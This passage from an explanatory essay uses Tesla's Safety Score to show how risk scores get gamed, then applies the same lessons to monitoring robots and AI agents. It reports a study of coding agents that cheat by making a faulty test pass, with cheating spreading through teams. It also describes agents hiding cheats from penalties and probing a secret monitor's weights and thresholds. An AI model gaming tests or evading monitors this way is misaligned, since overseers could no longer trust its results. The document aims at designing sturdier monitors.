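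The motorway driver scores higher despite frequent tailgating because tailgating hardly affects the score. A driver who tailgates up to the formula's cap of 60% but is otherwise perfect scores 98.6, while one whose only fault is 1% hard braking scores 98.0. This may be because people who tailgate probably also brake hard and set off warnings, so a model that already includes those two signals would give tailgating little extra weight. Such a formula can predict collisions well and still be a poor guide to what a driver should change.

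Hard braking is also measured as a ratio, so a driver can lower the figure without braking hard any less. Suppose the city driver's 3% comes from 3 seconds of hard braking in 100 seconds of braking. If they drive round the block and add another 100 seconds of moderate braking, the figure halves to 1.5% and the score rises from 88.7 to 93.1. In the 2021 version, miles on Autosteer, Tesla's automatic steering, diluted the collision warnings in a similar way, because the miles counted towards the total but warnings during them did not.

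### What drivers did, and what Tesla measured

Some drivers found these tricks quickly. One told Vice or its readers online that he was improving his score by "going around the block a few times before going home" and by not braking for a cyclist who had crossed on red. autoevolution's *Consumer Reports Concludes Safety Score Beta Can Lead to Dangerous Driving* describes drivers on Twitter discussing coasting at stop signs and speeding up through yellow lights. Testers at the magazine Consumer Reports kept exceeding the hard-braking limit in their own Tesla. When they tried to avoid braking hard, according to Teslarati, they coasted through an intersection or failed to stop completely for a pedestrian.

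Careful drivers also lost points. Teslarati reported on one who braked at a yellow light that changed quickly, and InsideEVs reported on another who had to stop because the car in front had stopped hard.

Other owners thought the score helped. In CleanTechnica's *I’d Bet Tesla’s “Safety Score” Has Increased Safe Driving Significantly* (2021), the writer had held a 99 for days and was "obsessing" over braking, turning and following distance. A second CleanTechnica article, *Amplifying Anti-Tesla Conspiracy Theorists Isn’t A Good Look For Consumer Reports* (2021), objected that Consumer Reports had relied on an anonymous Tesla critic's tweet. All of this evidence is anecdotal. It shows that the score could reward bad driving and that some people noticed, but not how many acted on it or whether anyone crashed as a result.

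The main measured figure came from Tesla, which said on an October 2021 earnings call that customers using the score were 30% less likely to have a collision (Mihalascu, 2021, *Tesla Says Safety Score Users Are 30% Less Likely To Crash*). About 150,000 cars were using it. If each had driven 1,000 miles by then, and one collision per million miles was normal, Tesla would have expected about 150 collisions and seen about 105, a gap too large to be due to chance.

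Self-selection is a more serious problem. Suppose that careful drivers have 0.6 collisions per million miles and careless ones 1.4, and that other Tesla owners are an even mix, averaging 1.0. If 90% of the people who sign up for monitoring are careful, the group will average 0.68, 32% lower than other owners, even if the score changes nobody's driving. The report of Tesla's figure doesn't mention any adjustment for this. People may also have driven more carefully than usual for a few weeks to get the beta.

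### How a fitted formula stops predicting

When drivers aren't yet trying to score well, hard braking is a useful warning sign because inattentive drivers notice hazards late. Suppose that 500 attentive drivers have a hard-braking rate of 1% and 0.6 collisions per million miles, while 500 inattentive drivers have a rate of 5% and 1.4 collisions per million miles. A formula fitted to these drivers would correctly predict an average of 1.0 collisions per million miles.

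Then a score rewards low hard braking, and half of the inattentive drivers get down to 1%. The result depends on how they do it:

| How the 250 drivers change | Predicted average | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| They look further ahead, and their rate falls to 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| They stop braking when they should, and their rate rises to 1.6 | 0.80 | 1.05 |

The braking data are identical in both rows, so only collisions can distinguish them. In the second row, the score improves while the roads get more dangerous. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually summarised as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends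 on how often the measure and the true goal differ by an extreme amount, as they do when a driver runs a red light to protect a braking score.

Refitting the formula to new collisions helps, but only after the collisions have happened, and drivers can then adapt to the new version.

### Later versions and insurance

Tesla has revised the formula several times:

| Version | Miles of data | Notable features | Extra risk from 1 point of hard braking | Extra risk from 10 points of unsafe following |
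|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 6 billion | The five original factors | 12.7% | 1.5% |
| 2.1 | 30 billion | Includes speeding, late-night driving and unbuckled driving | 18.3% | 4.4% |
| 2.2 | 22 billion | No collision warnings | 23.6% | 2.8% |
| 3.0 | 26.5 billion | Optional credit for FSD miles | 25.9% | 1.9% |

Several changes fixed faults that drivers had complained about. From version 2.1 at the latest, cars with newer hardware ignored braking at yellow lights they had detected, and Autosteer miles no longer diluted the rate of warnings. Version 2.2 removed the warnings from the score, which Teslarati called a highly criticised factor. The weight on tailgating tripled and then fell by more than half. The versions have different factors, so their weights aren't strictly comparable, but a designer should be wary of treating any one fitted weight as a measure of how dangerous a behaviour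 is.

Some factors predict collisions without measuring how well someone drives. Under version 2.2, a night worker with a late-night figure of 10% who drives perfectly scores about 92. That is reasonable for pricing insurance, since driving at night is riskier, but much less reasonable for deciding who is attentive enough to supervise experimental software. According to autoevolution, Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, similarly objected that the first version used insurers' risk factors rather than safety factors.

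Insurance has become an important use of the score. When Tesla started selling insurance in Texas in 2021, it based premiums on the score alone, according to a report from the City University of New York's journalism school. In 2025, the company scheduled version 2.2 of the score for insurance customers in ten states.

Version 3.0, which BASENOR's *Tesla Safety Score v3.0 Is Live* dates to April 2026, makes one of the displayed numbers easy to raise. According to Tesla's *Safety Score*, the app now shows a combined score in which every mile on FSD counts as 100. A driver who scores 80 by hand gets 90 by using FSD for half of their miles, and 98 by using it for 90% of them. This could be fair if FSD is as safe as the best human driving, but the formula gives FSD miles 100 without measuring how safe they were.

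### Goodhart's law and the four signals

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimising a measure can break its connection to the goal. Each can affect one of the signals in Robot A's score, and each needs a different response from the designer.

**Regressional** Goodhart comes from noise. Selecting the best readings also selects for errors that make readings look better. Suppose the true motor temperatures in a fleet have a standard deviation of 5 °C and so do the sensors' errors. A robot that reads 10 °C cooler than average can then be expected to be only 5 °C cooler. An operator who gives the heaviest loads to the coolest-looking robots will overestimate how much margin those robots have. If a reading 10 °C below average comes from averaging two independent sensors, the expected difference rises to 6.7 °C, but Manheim and Garrabrant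 point out that no inexact measure can avoid this effect completely. The operator should take a fresh reading before relying on an unusually good one.

**Extremal** Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system into unusual conditions, where the old relationship no longer holds. When plans are detailed, low plan deviation usually means that a robot did as it was told. But the lowest deviations may come from plans so vague that almost nothing counts as a departure. For example, "go to the loading bay" allows any route, and "tidy the customer database" allows an agent to delete half the records. The designer should require a minimum level of detail, such as a waypoint every two metres or a list of records the agent may change. The designer should also set the plan before the task starts and log later edits. Otherwise an agent could rewrite its plan to match what it has already done.

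**Causal** Goodhart occurs when somebody changes the measure without changing the thing it stands for. A technician with no wish to cheat might delete a busy doorway from the hazard map because it causes nuisance alarms. Measured proximity to hazards then falls, but people still walk through the doorway. To prevent this, the system can calculate distance from live sensors as well as the map, and someone outside the operations team can approve deletions.

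**Adversarial** Goodhart involves someone with a different goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known example is the story, possibly a legend, that colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A supervisor whose bonus depends on having no overdue checks has a similar incentive to click "reviewed" on forty robots in a minute. If any reply from its supervisor resets the clock, a software agent could reset it by asking a trivial question. How far a review resets the clock should therefore depend on what the reviewer examined, as in the partial reset for drones, and the agent should have no control over when a review counts.

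Tesla's case is mostly adversarial, since the company created the incentive and drivers found their own ways to respond. But the variants often occur together, and a driver with a lucky week of green lights would also benefit from the regressional variant.

### When the operator games the score

Operators want fewer interruptions, and they usually control the settings. If Robot A's operator raises the tolerated deviation from 1.0 m to 1.5 m and the allowed time between reviews from 60 to 90 minutes, the robot's score falls from 0.555 to 0.465. That is below the threshold of 0.50, so the alarm stops even though the robot hasn't moved. Either change might be sensible, so someone reading the settings file wouldn't see anything that looked like cheating.

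A good safeguard is to recalculate the scores of past near-misses under the proposed settings before adopting those settings. If they would have silenced an alarm that mattered, the operator needs a better reason than convenience to adopt them. Someone whose performance is judged by the number of stoppages should not approve the change.

### When an agent games the score

An agent can game a score without intending to. Suppose a company tests 100 versions of a robot's software and keeps the one with the lowest average risk score. If one version happens to approach people from behind shelves, where the sensors can't detect them, its hazard signal stays near zero and the company may well choose that version. Training an agent to minimise the score has the same effect, but over many more small variations. Limits that rise after each intervention, as in *RATION*, would also reward an agent for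 triggering a few interventions early.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considered the models in its experiments too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately, but warned that later ones might. Today's models can manipulate a test. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study reward hacking, which means getting a passing result by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

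Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions prohibited bypassing the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the answer it wanted. Some agents also had a record of their teammates' submissions. These are some of the results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model in most of the experiments:

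| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Alone, but told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| In a team whose record contains only honest work | 4% |
| In a team whose record contains a cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer has judged a teammate's cheat, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on the next problem. When they were given a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated.

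Vaid then placed one cheating agent in networks of 256, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours and nothing was marked as accepted. Three rounds after the first exposure, 30% of agents were cheating. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the others. An operator who scores each agent separately would miss this pattern, so an agent's risk score should probably rise when an agent whose work it reads is caught cheating. On a second problem, though, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated.

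Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record marked the cheat as accepted. Adding a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

The experiments tested pass-or-fail grading rather than a risk score, and an agent could pass only by cheating. Most also began with a cheat that Vaid had planted. They therefore give little idea of how often agents cheat in ordinary work. The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Even so, the results are a good reason not to let agents read a shared log of which actions passed the monitor. Agents could learn from such a log which cheats work and conclude that they are allowed.

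### Making a score harder to game

The most useful precaution is to calculate the signals outside the agent. A ceiling camera can measure a robot's position, and a guard can record a software agent's actions instead of relying on the agent's account. The operator should also avoid using the monitoring score as a training target. Research that Vaid cites found that penalising a model for detected cheating can teach it to hide the cheating.

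A composite is sometimes harder to game than a single measure because improving one signal can worsen another. Thomas and Uminsky (2022) recommend a range of metrics for this reason in *Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI*. But Manheim (2023) warns in *Building less-flawed metrics* that extra metrics add little if people can exploit them all in the same way. If Robot A's plan deviation and hazard proximity both depend on the robot's own estimate of its position, one false estimate can make both look better.

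Manheim also suggests "pre-gaming", in which designers look for ways to cheat a metric before they introduce it. For Robot A, they could ask someone to get the score below 0.50 without moving the robot away from the person. Another suggestion is to set a standard to meet instead of a number to maximise. A supervisor could require a score below 0.50 but give no extra reward for scoring 0.10 instead of 0.40. The agent would then have less reason to look for tricks once its score is below the threshold.

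Operators should also audit runs that scored low, because a successful trick produces a low score and checking only the alarms will miss it. If 2% of low-scoring runs are dangerous, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one. If careful auditors find no dangerous runs in 100, the true rate is probably below 3%. The agent should have no way to tell which runs the auditors will choose.

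### Should the formula be secret?

Tesla published its formula, which made the score easier to game because anyone could work out that avoiding one hard stop raised it more than keeping a safe distance. Publishing the formula also let outsiders find its faults. Vice pointed out within days that it left out speeding, which Tesla later added. By contrast, hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model, which was proprietary, for about three years before the University of Michigan tested it.

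Manheim lists secrecy as one defence against gaming, along with random weights and choosing the metric after the event. All three can seem unfair to the people being measured and make it harder for them to learn what to improve. Secrecy also becomes less effective when people receive repeated or real-time feedback, so it is poorly suited to a live score. An agent that knew its four normalised signals and saw their weighted sum could work out all four weights from as few as four different readings. Even if it saw only whether an alarm sounded, it could test different distances to find the threshold, halving the uncertainty each time, so that ten tests would narrow a range of 3 m to about 3 mm.

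Keeping the formula secret does not stop operators from gaming it, because they have to know it to set up the score. Preventing that requires disclosing the formula to someone else, such as a safety regulator or an independent auditor.

For drivers, the conflict is hard to avoid, because the person who could game the score also pays the premium and deserves an explanation. With robots and software agents, the party that could game the score is usually not the one owed an explanation. Nearby workers, customers and regulators have a strong claim to know how the score works, while the agent has no need to see it. An operator can therefore publish the formula and its test results without giving the agent access to the live score, the alarm log or the choice of runs to audit. A language model may still learn the formula from its training data or the web, so the score has to stay reliable even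 when the agent knows how it works.
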